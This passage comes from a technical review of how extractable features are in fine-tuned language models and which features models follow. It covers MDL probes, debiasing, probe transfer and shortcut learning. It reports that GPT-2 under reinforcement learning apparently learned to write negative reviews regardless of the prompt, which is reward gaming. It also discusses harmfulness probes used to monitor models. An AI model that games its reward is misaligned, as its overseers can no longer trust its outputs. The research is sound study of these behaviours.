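| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

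Ordinary fine-tuning made overlap much easier to extract than in pretrained BERT, and every debiasing method tested on MNLI made it easier still. The code for 18,542 labels shrank from about 5,800 bits after ordinary fine-tuning to about 3,800 with the best focal-loss model. Negation showed the same pattern, with compression rising from 3.48 to between 4.41 and 5.24 on SNLI and from 2.97 to at most 3.31 on FEVER.

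There were exceptions. On SNLI, confidence regularization and one version of the focal loss improved accuracy on HANS while making overlap slightly less extractable than ordinary fine-tuning did (4.2 and 4.1, compared with 4.6). For negation on MNLI, every method raised compression, but some did not improve accuracy on the hard test examples.

Mendelson and Belinkov also correlated the gain in robustness with the extractability of the cue across methods. The correlation was positive in six of seven combinations of cue and dataset, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, and was −0.26 in the seventh, negation on MNLI. Each correlation is weak evidence on its own, because it is based on six to eight models and would not pass a conventional 5% significance test. An experiment that varied only $\gamma$ provides better evidence. As $\gamma$ rose from 1 to 4, making debiasing stronger, compression rose for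 both overlap and subsequence.

On average, nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and the number of the subject, were about as easy to extract from the debiased models as from the ordinary fine-tuned one, so debiasing did not make everything more extractable. Ordinary fine-tuning had made most of these properties harder to extract. It lowered compression for tense from 3.05 to 2.38 but raised it for overlap from 1.9 to 3.2. The comparison is rough because the two tasks use different sentences and amounts of data, but fine-tuning appears to have changed which feature was more extractable.

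### Why use and extractability can part ways

A cue can survive debiasing because a model's outputs need not depend on information that a probe can still extract. It is less clear why the cue should become more extractable.

The focal loss itself suggests a reason, though Mendelson and Belinkov did not test it. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the true probability of label $y$ for input $x$, the main model minimizes the expected loss by predicting

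$$p_m(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\,\big(1 - p_b(y \mid x)\big)^{\gamma}.$$

Suppose a pair's label is uncertain, with a 0.6 probability of entailment, and the other two labels are treated as one. If the weak model is undecided, the main model should predict 0.6. If the weak model gives entailment a probability of 0.8 because the words overlap, the main model should predict 0.27 with $\gamma = 1$ and 0.09 with $\gamma = 2$. The best main model therefore lowers its probability of entailment to correct for overlap, which requires it to detect overlap. This correction grows with $\gamma$, as compression did in the experiment. The formula makes no such correction for pairs whose label is certain, so this explanation matters only to the extent that some labels are uncertain.

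It also complicates the results on HANS. All the HANS pairs in the table overlap without entailment, so a model that treats overlap as evidence against entailment will do well on them even though its outputs still depend on overlap. FEVER gives a cleaner comparison because its symmetric test set is built so that a classifier reading only the claim can do no better than guess, and a model gains nothing by reversing the usual link between negation and the label. The best focal-loss model scored 62.2% on this set, against 56.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, and had the highest compression for negation. Its outputs relied less on negation while negation became easier to extract, although both changes were modest.

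### Probes that survive a change of model

Before 2026, the main argument for expecting representations to survive fine-tuning came from *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which found that fine-tuning on synthetic tasks mostly added a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already had. Abilities that seemed lost returned after a little more training. This seems to conflict with the distortion that Kumar and colleagues described, but the two groups studied different models and measured different things, and neither tested whether a fixed probe keeps working.

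*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether probes trained on a base model still work after the model is fine-tuned. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as killing a person and killing a Python process. Tsatsos trained them on four base models and applied them unchanged to distilled versions, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base models on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1. Rotation is the angle between the safety directions of a base model and its distilled version, where each direction runs from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one.

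| Base model | Base probe, base model (AUROC) | Same probe, distilled model | New probe, distilled model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The old probes performed almost as well after fine-tuning, despite rotations of more than 30°. On the developers' own instruction-tuned models, the angle was between 17° and 34° and AUROC changed by −0.006 to +0.027. New probes did slightly better than the old ones throughout, so the information had moved a little but was not lost.

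A probe's score depends only on the component of the activation along its weight vector. If the activations spread equally in all directions, then after a rotation by $\theta$ the old probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation that a new one could achieve, which is 87% at 30°. The old probes kept between 88% and 98%, more than $\cos\theta$ in all four families. Part of the rotation was probably into directions that don't affect the probes' scores. Another 38 directions, built as controls from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by comparable amounts, so the rotation was not specific to the safety direction.

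The probes' ranking of requests transferred to the distilled models better than their threshold did. On a second set of prompts, probes trained on the base models wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them, although AUROC changed by at most 0.042. This looks like a shift in the scores, much of which a new threshold could correct. The high error rate on the base models also means that the probes partly respond to how alarming a request sounds, so their success is not quite evidence that a representation of harm survived.

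### Similar activations, different sparse features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared activations before and after fine-tuning without training probes. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on language inference, arithmetic, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools, with at most 2,000 examples per task. The cosine similarity between a token's two activation vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, was at least 0.960 in every layer tested. Chopra then passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. Similarity between the resulting sparse features fell as low as 0.557, in layer 22 of the language-inference model. In layer 7 of the same model, similarity was 0.996 for the activations and 0.874 for the sparse features.

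A high cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning does not guarantee that a feature is stable. Suppose an activation has a large coordinate that is always 10 and a small one that is +1 for Spanish and −1 for English. If fine-tuning reverses the sign of the small coordinate, a language probe trained beforehand will be wrong about every passage, yet the cosine similarity is $(100-1)/(100+1) = 0.98$. Real activations also contain a few very large coordinates. Tsatsos found that these coordinates made unscaled cosines between safety directions vary from 0.63 to 0.99 across splits of the same data, and therefore rescaled the coordinates before measuring any angle.

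The sparse features are better for testing small changes, but they are oversensitive. Each unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, so a slight shift can switch it on or off. The frozen autoencoder is in effect an old probe with up to 262,144 outputs. Chopra did not train a new one on the fine-tuned models, so the divergence cannot show whether information was lost or moved. Results also vary between models. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues, who tested autoencoders from base models on the corresponding chat models. They found that the one from Mistral-7B worked almost as well as an autoencoder trained on the chat model, while the one for Gemma v1 2B reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

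The two 2026 studies are compatible. A linear probe adds up evidence from thousands of coordinates and can tolerate changes that switch individual sparse units on and off. The kind of readout is a likelier explanation for the different results than the amount of fine-tuning, because the old readout survived in the study with much heavier fine-tuning (800,000 examples against 2,000).

### Fast changes in behaviour, slow changes in representation

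In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) study how long information lasts once a model has stopped using it. They pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar with four levels, in which every symbol can expand into any of several synonymous pairs of lower-level symbols. Then they deleted half of the expansion rules and fine-tuned the models on text from the reduced grammar. Because they knew which rule had produced each part of a sequence, they could track the models' outputs and representations separately.

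The models soon stopped generating the deleted rules, whose share fell from one half to almost zero. But when a deleted rule appeared in the context, the models still represented it almost exactly like its surviving synonyms and predicted the continuation correctly. The representations separated and the predictions got worse only after orders of magnitude more steps.

Luo and colleagues attribute the two speeds to two kinds of movement in the weights. The optimizer they used, Adam, takes steps of roughly the size of the learning rate $\eta$. If the steps keep pointing the same way, the weights travel a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the directions are random, the distance is about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Covering a given distance $d$ therefore takes

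$$t_{\text{steady}} \sim \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \sim \Big(\frac{d}{\eta}\Big)^{2}.$$

A learning rate ten times smaller should delay steady changes by a factor of 10 and random drift by a factor of 100. Across three learning rates, the suppression of behaviour scaled like steady change and the loss of representations scaled like random drift. Two further experiments support the explanation that drift erodes the representations. When the researchers changed the training loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely, the representations decayed on the same schedule. When they pulled the weights firmly back towards their pretrained values, the representations survived the whole run, but the model still stopped generating the deleted rules.

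They refitted their linear probe at every checkpoint, but only on sequences built from surviving rules, and tested it on sequences built from deleted ones. If the probe fails, the model no longer represents the two kinds of rule alike, though a probe trained on deleted rules might still read them. Relearning speed gives some independent evidence of whether the representation has decayed. Between the two timescales, models relearned deleted rules above the lowest level faster than new models learned them from scratch, but late in fine-tuning most of that advantage was gone. Relearning began to slow while the probe was still almost perfect, so slow relearning alone does not prove that a representation has decayed.

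They found a similar sequence in natural language, in a 34-million-parameter model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model had largely stopped writing in French long before step 100, but its representations of French sentences and scrambled versions of them became hard to tell apart only after that step. The step-100 checkpoint recovered its French almost immediately, while the step-1,000 checkpoint needed far more training. In two larger models for writing code, this delay between the change in output and the change in representations appeared in only some of the cases tested.

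Fine-tuning can also make a model use information that its hidden states already contained. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, tested Qwen3-VL 8B, a model that takes images and text, on simple diagrams of nodes and arrows. It answered questions about an arrow's direction with 53.9% accuracy, close to guessing, although linear probes could read the direction from its hidden states. They then fine-tuned the model on 4,900 examples with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small low-rank corrections to them.

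| Question | Before (%) | Language part tuned (%) | Vision and language parts tuned (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow direction | 53.9 | 70.8 | 72.7 | 50 |
| Two-step path exists | 55.9 | 59.1 | 68.0 | 50 |
| Number of incoming arrows | 53.7 | 71.1 | 63.8 | 20 |
| Number of outgoing arrows | 40.6 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 20 |

New probes on the fine-tuned models were about as accurate as the earlier ones, in much the same layers and places. When only the language part was tuned, the image encoder was unchanged, so the gains must have come from better use of what it already provided. The two-step paths are a partial exception, since accuracy on them rose much more when the image encoder was tuned as well. Yoshida and colleagues caution that their low-rank updates may have been too small to alter the representation much, or have altered it in ways that a linear probe does not detect.

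### Differences in training and differences in measurement

In these experiments, behaviour could change while the underlying information remained. Only Luo and colleagues saw the information decay, after very long training on data that left the feature out. No other fine-tuning run combined such long training with the feature's absence from the data, which probably explains why the harmfulness probes still worked after distillation while information about the deleted grammar rules eventually decayed.

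The remaining disagreement is between Yoshida and colleagues, who found linear readability unchanged, and Mendelson and Belinkov, who found it much higher after both ordinary and debiased fine-tuning. The training differed, since BERT's weights were all free to change and the diagram model's were not, but the studies also used different measures. In one of the SNLI experiments, debiasing raised a probe's accuracy on overlap only from 93.8% to 94.6%, while compression rose from 4.6 to 5.8, which cuts the code length by about a fifth. The diagram features may therefore have become more extractable with almost no change in probe accuracy. Comparing code lengths before and after fine-tuning would show whether this happened.

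## Experiments in which a target and a spurious feature compete

Code lengths measured before fine-tuning are most useful if they predict which feature the fine-tuned model will follow. Lovering and colleagues tested whether they do. They started from a puzzle about BERT, which treated word overlap as a sign of entailment after fine-tuning on the inference dataset MNLI. That rule failed for 10% of the overlapping pairs in the MNLI training data, and probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. The fine-tuned model therefore relied on word overlap even though a better feature was readable and the data favoured it.

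They expected the outcome to depend on relative extractability and on how much evidence the training data contains against the spurious feature.

### Four kinds of example

Two features that can each be present or absent divide the inputs into four sets. For the code detector trained on Spanish code and English prose, the sets look like this:

| Set | Contains code (target) | In Spanish (spurious) | Example | Used in training |
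|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes | Spanish code | yes |
| Neither | no | no | English prose | yes |
| Spurious-only | no | yes | Spanish prose | at a rate the researcher sets |
| Target-only | yes | no | English code | never |

Only the spurious-only examples contradict the spurious feature, so Lovering and colleagues measured the evidence by their share of the training set $D$:

$$\text{spurious-only rate} = \frac{|D_{\text{spurious-only}}|}{|D|}.$$

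The training set contains no target-only examples because attempts to repair real datasets usually add cases where a heuristic fails. After training, the error on new spurious-only examples shows how far the model still follows the spurious feature.

### An LSTM and four target features

Their simplest experiment used an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time. Each input was a sequence of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. They began with 200,000 examples, half with both features and half with neither, and replaced between 0% and 50% of them with spurious-only examples.

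| Target feature | Code length, spurious (kbits) | Code length, target (kbits) | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| Sequence begins with a duplicate | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two adjacent numbers are equal | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| First number equals last | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

When the target was "the number 1 occurs", the network made no errors once 200 of the 200,000 training examples (0.1%) were spurious-only. When the target was "first number equals last", it kept failing even when much of the training data contradicted the spurious feature.

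The exact ratios for the three hard features mean little. The codes for the last two are longer than the 200 kbits needed to encode the labels without a probe, because the network overfitted the early blocks. The experiment mainly contrasts one easy target with three very hard ones.

### Twenty pairs of grammatical features

In the main experiment, pretrained language models had to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The target features came from three areas of English grammar. The first is subject-verb agreement. The second is the rule that words like "ever" need a suitable context, so "no girl ever played" is acceptable and "a girl ever played" is not. The third is missing objects, as in "I know what you recognized", which is acceptable, unlike "I know that you recognized".

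Lovering and colleagues combined these target features with spurious features, such as sentence length, tense or the presence of particular words, to make 20 datasets. In one of them, every grammatical training sentence contained a negation word. A spurious-only example was "The student who was not wrong ever resigned", which contains "not" but is ungrammatical.

Each training set had 2,000 sentences, so a spurious-only rate of 0.1% meant two sentences. For each pair, they recorded the lowest tested rate at which the fine-tuned model's F-score exceeded 0.99. They computed Spearman's rank correlation between this rate and several measures of extractability. A correlation of −1 would mean that pairs with a higher value on the measure always needed fewer spurious-only sentences.

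| Model | Relative extractability | Code length, spurious alone | Code length, target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The more extractable the target was relative to the spurious feature, the less evidence the models needed. When the target was clearly more extractable, they followed it even with no spurious-only examples in training.

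The ratio predicted better than either code length alone, though for RoBERTa the advantage over the spurious feature's code length was only 0.01. Subtracting the code lengths instead of dividing them gave similar results. In every model except T5, most of the predictive power came from the spurious feature, so the case for a relative measure depends heavily on T5. The target may have contributed less because all 20 pairs drew their targets from the same three areas of grammar, so the targets probably varied less in difficulty.

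With only 20 pairs, the differences between models are uncertain. A rough 95% interval for GPT-2's correlation runs from −0.77 to −0.07, and even that interval assumes the pairs are independent, although many share a target. The order of the models also depends on which outcome is measured. In a web summary, Lovering and colleagues correlate relative extractability with the average F-score instead of the evidence needed. The correlation is then 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, while it falls to 0.14 for the LSTM with GloVe vectors. The LSTM's results are hard to interpret because it learned the target by itself on only 11 of the 20 datasets.

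Lovering and colleagues state that they did not establish causation. A third property, such as the number of words a feature depends on, might both shorten the feature's code and make fine-tuned models follow the feature. They suggest testing for causation by training the model on an intermediate task that makes the target easier to extract, then checking whether the model needs less evidence.

### Fine-tuning as the probe

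Lovering and colleagues froze no parameters when they computed their code lengths, so they measured how fast the whole model learns a feature in isolation, not how easily a small probe learns it from a frozen representation. A feature that a linear probe cannot read from the top layer could still have a short code if a few updates to the lower layers made it readable. In the notation $\mathrm{MDL}(f;\ \phi,\ A,\ n)$, the pretrained weights are the starting point of the learning procedure $A$, and $\phi$ only passes on the text.

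This choice suits a prediction about fine-tuning, but it also makes the predictor similar to the outcome. Target-only sentences were hard to construct in the grammatical experiment, so Lovering and colleagues measured the target's code length by training the network to separate "both" from "spurious-only" sentences. The network has to learn the same distinction in the competition once the training set contains spurious-only examples. To some extent, then, the result is that a network that quickly learns a distinction when trained on it alone also learns it quickly in a mixture. This overlap can't fully explain the result, because the target's code length alone predicted little.

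They checked this indirect method on the number sequences, where target-only examples were easy to make. Direct measurement ranked the four features in the same order, but the code length for "first number equals last" rose from 398 to 607 kbits. The choice of comparison set can therefore change a ratio by a third or more.

A probe on a frozen model can also predict the effect of full fine-tuning, at least in a related setting. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that language models had already learned, such as the one between a place and its continent, and trained a linear probe to read the answers from the frozen model. They then replaced each answer with a random animal and fine-tuned all of the model's weights on some of the new facts. For instance, they trained a model to pair Paris with "crab" and tested whether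 it also output "crab" for Munich.

In each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy across 70 relations had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy on the held-out places. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the size of the relation. The fine-tuned models' errors also tended to match the probe's. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the models' errors, compared with 8.8% when the wrong answers were shuffled.

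These models are much newer than BERT, and the correlations are stronger than those for the grammatical pairs. But each experiment involved only one relation. A model could have memorized every training fact separately, so the shared structure competed with memorization rather than with a second feature. The probe also measured accuracy, not the effort needed to reach it. These results therefore don't show that a *ratio* of frozen code lengths predicts which of two features wins.

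Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *MultiContrievers*, come close to making that inference. They trained 25 document retrievers (models that match queries to texts), each from a version of BERT with a different random seed. They then probed the vectors of biographies for the subject's gender and occupation. Retriever training made both features more extractable but narrowed the gap between them. Citing Lovering and colleagues, they concluded that the retrievers should be less likely than BERT to use gender as a shortcut for occupation. But Lovering and colleagues got their result by retraining whole networks, whereas *MultiContrievers* applied probes to finished vectors.

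They also ran a more informative experiment, an intervention that removed gender from the vectors. Retrieval scores fell by 5 points on queries that depended on gender and did not change on queries about entities without a gender. The retrievers were therefore using the information. The performance gap between queries about men and queries about women remained, so it was not caused by gender in the representations. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect that the queries or the document collection caused the gap.

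### Shortcuts in question answering

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, extended the idea to reading comprehension, again by retraining whole models. In the SQuAD dataset, a model must find the answer to a question in a passage. They examined three shortcuts: choosing an answer from the first sentence, choosing one from the sentence most similar to the question, and choosing the only phrase of the right type, such as the only date. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions where all three shortcuts worked and tested them on questions where only one did. Both models scored highest on the questions where only the first-sentence shortcut worked.

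| Shortcut that works | Code length, BERT (kbits) | Code length, RoBERTa (kbits) |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| Similar sentence | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| Answer type | 5.75 | 4.52 |

BERT preferred the shortcut with the shortest code. In RoBERTa, the similar-sentence shortcut had the shortest code, but the model preferred a different one, so code length would have predicted its preference incorrectly on this dataset. The two models have the same architecture, so the difference in the order of code lengths comes from pretraining. On another dataset, NaturalQuestions, the position shortcut had by far the shortest code in both models, and both preferred it.

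Unlike in the grammatical measurement, the model had to answer the questions, not merely detect whether a shortcut applied, so the code lengths also reflect the difficulty of the rest of the task. RoBERTa may have had a shorter code for similar-sentence questions partly because it was better at answering them properly.

Shinoda and colleagues also report that more learnable shortcuts needed a smaller share of counterexamples, which seems to contradict Lovering and colleagues. But the two papers define success differently. Lovering and colleagues required nearly perfect performance, whereas Shinoda and colleagues looked for the point where a model scored equally well with and without the shortcut. BERT reached that point for the position shortcut when 70% of the training questions were counterexamples, but almost never reached it for the other two shortcuts on SQuAD. However, a question whose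 answer lies in the sentence most similar to the question may be easier even for a model that ignores the shortcut, so a remaining gap in scores is weak evidence that the model still relies on it.

### The same test with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to increase the numerical reward its outputs receive. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether relative extractability also predicts the outcome of this kind of training. They gave GPT-2 the beginnings of film reviews, with short prefixes that carried the target and spurious features. GPT-2 had to continue the review positively if the target feature was present and negatively if it was absent.

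A separate model judged how positive the text was. If $M(x+y)$ is its score for prompt $x$ followed by continuation $y$, and $t(x)$ is the target feature, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} M(x+y) & \text{if } t(x)=1,\\ -M(x+y) & \text{if } t(x)=0,\end{cases}$$

rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that follows the spurious feature earns high reward on "both" and "neither" prompts but writes the wrong kind of review for the two sets that separate the features.

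| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL, spurious | MDL, target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Hyphen at the start | 171 | 907 | 0.19 |
| High rating out of ten | An extra word after the rating | 117 | 207 | 0.57 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The prefix begins with "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 |
| Dollar sign, after any number sign | Number sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 |
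| Dollar sign, before any number sign | Number sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 |
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 897 | 159 | 5.64 |

With no spurious-only prompts in training, average reward on the two separating sets rose with relative extractability. For the targets with the highest relative extractability, reward on spurious-only prompts was high even without such prompts in training. The film, rating and spaces tasks needed them at rates of 1%, 5% and 50% respectively to reach high reward, the order that relative extractability predicts.

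The top and bottom rows make the cleanest comparison because they contain the same two features, the hyphen and the spaces, with their roles exchanged. When the hyphen was the target, GPT-2 followed it even without counterexamples. When the hyphen was spurious, GPT-2 followed the spaces only if half the training prompts contradicted the hyphen. Since each feature served in both roles, the roles alone can't explain this difference.

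Learning to ignore the spurious feature did not guarantee that GPT-2 had learned the target. On target-only prompts, which were absent from training, more evidence clearly helped only in the rating task. In the spaces task, a high spurious-only rate made the reward on "both" prompts collapse. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative reviews regardless of the prompt, which earns full reward on every spurious-only and "neither" example.

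Six pairs is a small sample, and Cruz and colleagues excluded runs in which the trained model failed to earn high reward on "neither" prompts. They defend this as normal practice, since developers would discard such a model, but it means the correlation describes only successful training runs. A second set of four tasks, based on toxicity instead of sentiment, also showed a positive correlation.

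### A small model's code lengths for a large model

Cruz and colleagues also trained GPT-2 large on the sentiment tasks and found a positive correlation. But because of limited hardware, they measured code lengths only in small GPT-2, so they plotted the large model's rewards against the small model's ratios, which they describe as a proxy.

The small model's ratios support the claim that a feature's extractability *in GPT-2 large* predicts its use there only if they fall in roughly the same order as the large model's ratios. The positive correlation does not show that they do. Suppose the small model's ratios correlate with the large model's rewards at 0.7, and the large model's own ratios would too if someone measured them. The two sets of ratios could still be completely uncorrelated with each other, because each might account for a different part of the variation in reward.

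Even if the ratios fell in the same order in both models, their values could differ. If every ratio in GPT-2 large were twice the small model's, the rank correlation with reward would be the same. But the ratio would rise from 0.57 to 1.14 for the rating task and from 0.65 to 1.30 for the film task, making the target the more extractable feature in both. The proxy hides any such change because it assigns the same ratio to both models.

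The experiment supports the narrower but still useful claim that code lengths from a small model can help predict how a larger related model will behave after training. This could be because extractability is similar in both models, or because almost any language model can easily use simple surface cues, such as a hyphen at the start.

### The same feature names in two networks

Cruz and colleagues also repeated the experiment with number sequences, using a small four-layer transformer. It received ten digits and earned reward for writing an increasing sequence if the target was present and a decreasing one otherwise. The spurious feature was again the presence of a 2, and the four targets were defined as in the LSTM experiment.

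| Target feature | Relative extractability, LSTM | Relative extractability, transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 occurs | 1.259 | 1.01 |
| Begins with a duplicate | 0.002 | 0.53 |
| Adjacent duplicate | 0.001 | 0.42 |
| First equals last | 0.001 | 0.29 |

The features come in the same order, but the ratios for the three hard ones differ by factors of more than 200. A single value for the relative extractability of "first number equals last" could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than 200.

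The switch from an LSTM to a transformer could explain the difference, since a transformer can compare distant positions directly, while an LSTM has to carry the first number through the whole sequence. But the vocabulary also shrank from 50,000 symbols to 10, which could explain it too. With 10 symbols, the first and last can match in only 10 ways, and a network can memorize them all. With 50,000, a set of 100,000 positive examples would contain each match only about twice, so the LSTM had to learn something much closer to a general test for equality.

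The amount of data also limits how low the ratio can go. An easy feature takes a few hundred bits to encode, almost regardless of the size of the dataset, but the code length of a feature the network fails to learn grows with every label. A ratio near 0.001 is possible with 200,000 labels, whereas with 1,000 labels, an easy feature at 200 bits and an unlearned one at 1,000 would give 0.2. The transformer's code lengths were all below 750 bits, which suggests that there were far fewer labels to encode. Separating the effect of architecture would require training both networks on the same sequences, with the same number of labels.

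### Availability and predictivity in image models

The language experiments measured extractability and then looked for a correlation. Work on image classifiers has manipulated something similar directly. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it from the input. They built inputs from two numerical features, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut $z_s$:

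$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c.$$

$w_s$ and $w_c$ are random unit vectors. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut larger in the input, and so more available, without making it more predictive. Because some reliance on an imperfect but informative cue is reasonable, each trained network's reliance on the shortcut was compared with that of the statistically best classifier.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the larger one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied on it too heavily even if it was less predictive than the core feature. The bias was stronger in deeper networks. ResNet-18, a standard image network, behaved similarly when the features were the colours of two shapes and availability was the area each shape covered.

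The same pattern appeared with more natural pictures of birds, where the background served as the shortcut. Removing patches of the background or removing its colour raised a classifier's accuracy on birds in misleading surroundings. Because these experiments changed the images themselves, they give better causal evidence than a correlation across feature pairs. However, they manipulated a property of the input, not a measured code length.

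Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer, using an approximation that treats training as a form of regression. In a linear network, availability produced no bias at all. In a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the difference in sensitivity to features 1 and 2 has the same sign as

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2,$$

where $a_i$ is a feature's amplification and $\mu_i$ increases with its predictivity. A feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.28$, and one that agrees 85% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.04$. The less reliable feature therefore has the greater influence once it is about 1.24 times as large as the other. The formula gives only the direction of the difference, not its size, and the derivation assumes tightly clustered data. But it also makes the bias depend on the network: the same amplified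 feature that misleads a ReLU network leaves a linear one unbiased.

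## Ranking 37 features by probe and by fine-tuning

The grammatical experiments compared 20 pairs of features, and the reinforcement learning experiments compared only a handful. The 2026 study that provided the example of Spanish code and English prose compared 663 pairs. Its researchers did part of the work with an automated research scaffold (software that lets AI models carry out experiments) from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. They gave each feature a score, called its feature strength, and tested whether the difference between two features' scores predicts which one a classifier will follow.

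### One score per feature

Each of the 37 features has two values. Some concern the surface of a text, such as whether it contains code. Others concern style (Spanish or English, confident or hedged), structure (a story or an explanation) or content (true or false, harmful or harmless advice). The rest are changes that a program makes to the text, such as inserting the word "walnut" once, adding a random string, capitalizing every letter, or converting the text to leetspeak, which turns "leetspeak" into "l33t5p34k".

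Each pair of features again divides the passages into four cells. The classifier trains on two opposite cells, such as Spanish code and English prose, and is tested on the other two, where the features conflict. Neither feature is the target, since the aim is only to see which one the classifier follows. The researchers could build all four cells for 663 of the 666 possible pairs, and they trained on each pair of opposite cells in turn, for a total of 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the features one at a time. Both classes drew on the same topics, so the classifier could not use topic to predict the label.

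The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, and three kinds of classifier.

| Method | What training changes | What the classifier reads |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | every weight in the model | the passage, followed by a question asking for category X or Y |
| Averaged probe | a linear classifier only | activations averaged over the passage's tokens |
| Answer-token probe | a linear classifier only | activations at the last token of the question, just before the answer |

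On a conflicting passage, feature $f$ implies one label and feature $g$ the other. The researchers took the log-odds of $f$'s label over $g$'s and averaged them over the two test cells to get a margin $\Delta(f,g)$. They measured it in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, so a margin of 5 nats means odds of about 148 to 1. They then looked for strengths $s$ such that

$$\Delta(f,g) \approx s_f - s_g.$$

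Elo ratings in chess work similarly. Each player has one number, and the expected result of a game depends only on the difference between the two players' numbers. Adding the same constant to every strength therefore leaves the expected results unchanged.

Such scores might not have existed, because the features could have beaten each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. To test the scores, the researchers left out one pair at a time, refitted the strengths on the rest and predicted the missing margin.

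| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ on pairs left out of the fit | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winners predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| $f$ beats $h$, given that $f$ beats $g$ and $g$ beats $h$ | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Passage length, topic and paragraph layout predicted winners at or barely above chance. A predictor that used only the words in the passages reached about 0.67, which is unsurprising because some of the features are differences in vocabulary.

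Feature strength measures feature use rather than description length, since it depends on which of two rules a classifier applies when both fit the training data. A linear probe might learn either feature perfectly when trained on it alone and still follow the same one on every passage where the two conflict. But the feature strengths measured with the probe come from a frozen model, so they can forecast what fine-tuning will do, much as Lovering and colleagues used description lengths.

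The researchers rate the study as slightly less rigorous than a halfway progress report from MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. They did not review the code in detail, and checked the work mainly by reading the AI's write-ups, running an automated reviewer and confirming that the code reproduced the headline numbers. They think at least one conclusion is probably wrong, but give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. They worry most about the generated passages, because they only spot-checked those.

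### Why the averaged probe follows the larger activation difference

For the averaged probe, the scores have a simple explanation. Write each feature as $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose that a passage's averaged activation is a baseline plus one vector per feature:

$$h = \mu + f\,u + g\,v.$$

Averaged over both values of $g$, the activations for passages with $f = +1$ differ from those for passages with $f = -1$ by $2u$, and the corresponding difference for $g$ is $2v$. The lengths of $u$ and $v$ therefore measure how far each feature moves the activations.

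In training, the two features always agree. One class has mean $\mu + u + v$ and the other $\mu - u - v$, so the class means differ by $2(u+v)$.

A linear classifier with a strong penalty on large weights points along that difference. Rosasco (2014), in *Regularized Least Squares Classification*, derives this for a classifier trained with squared error. Up to a constant factor, its weights are

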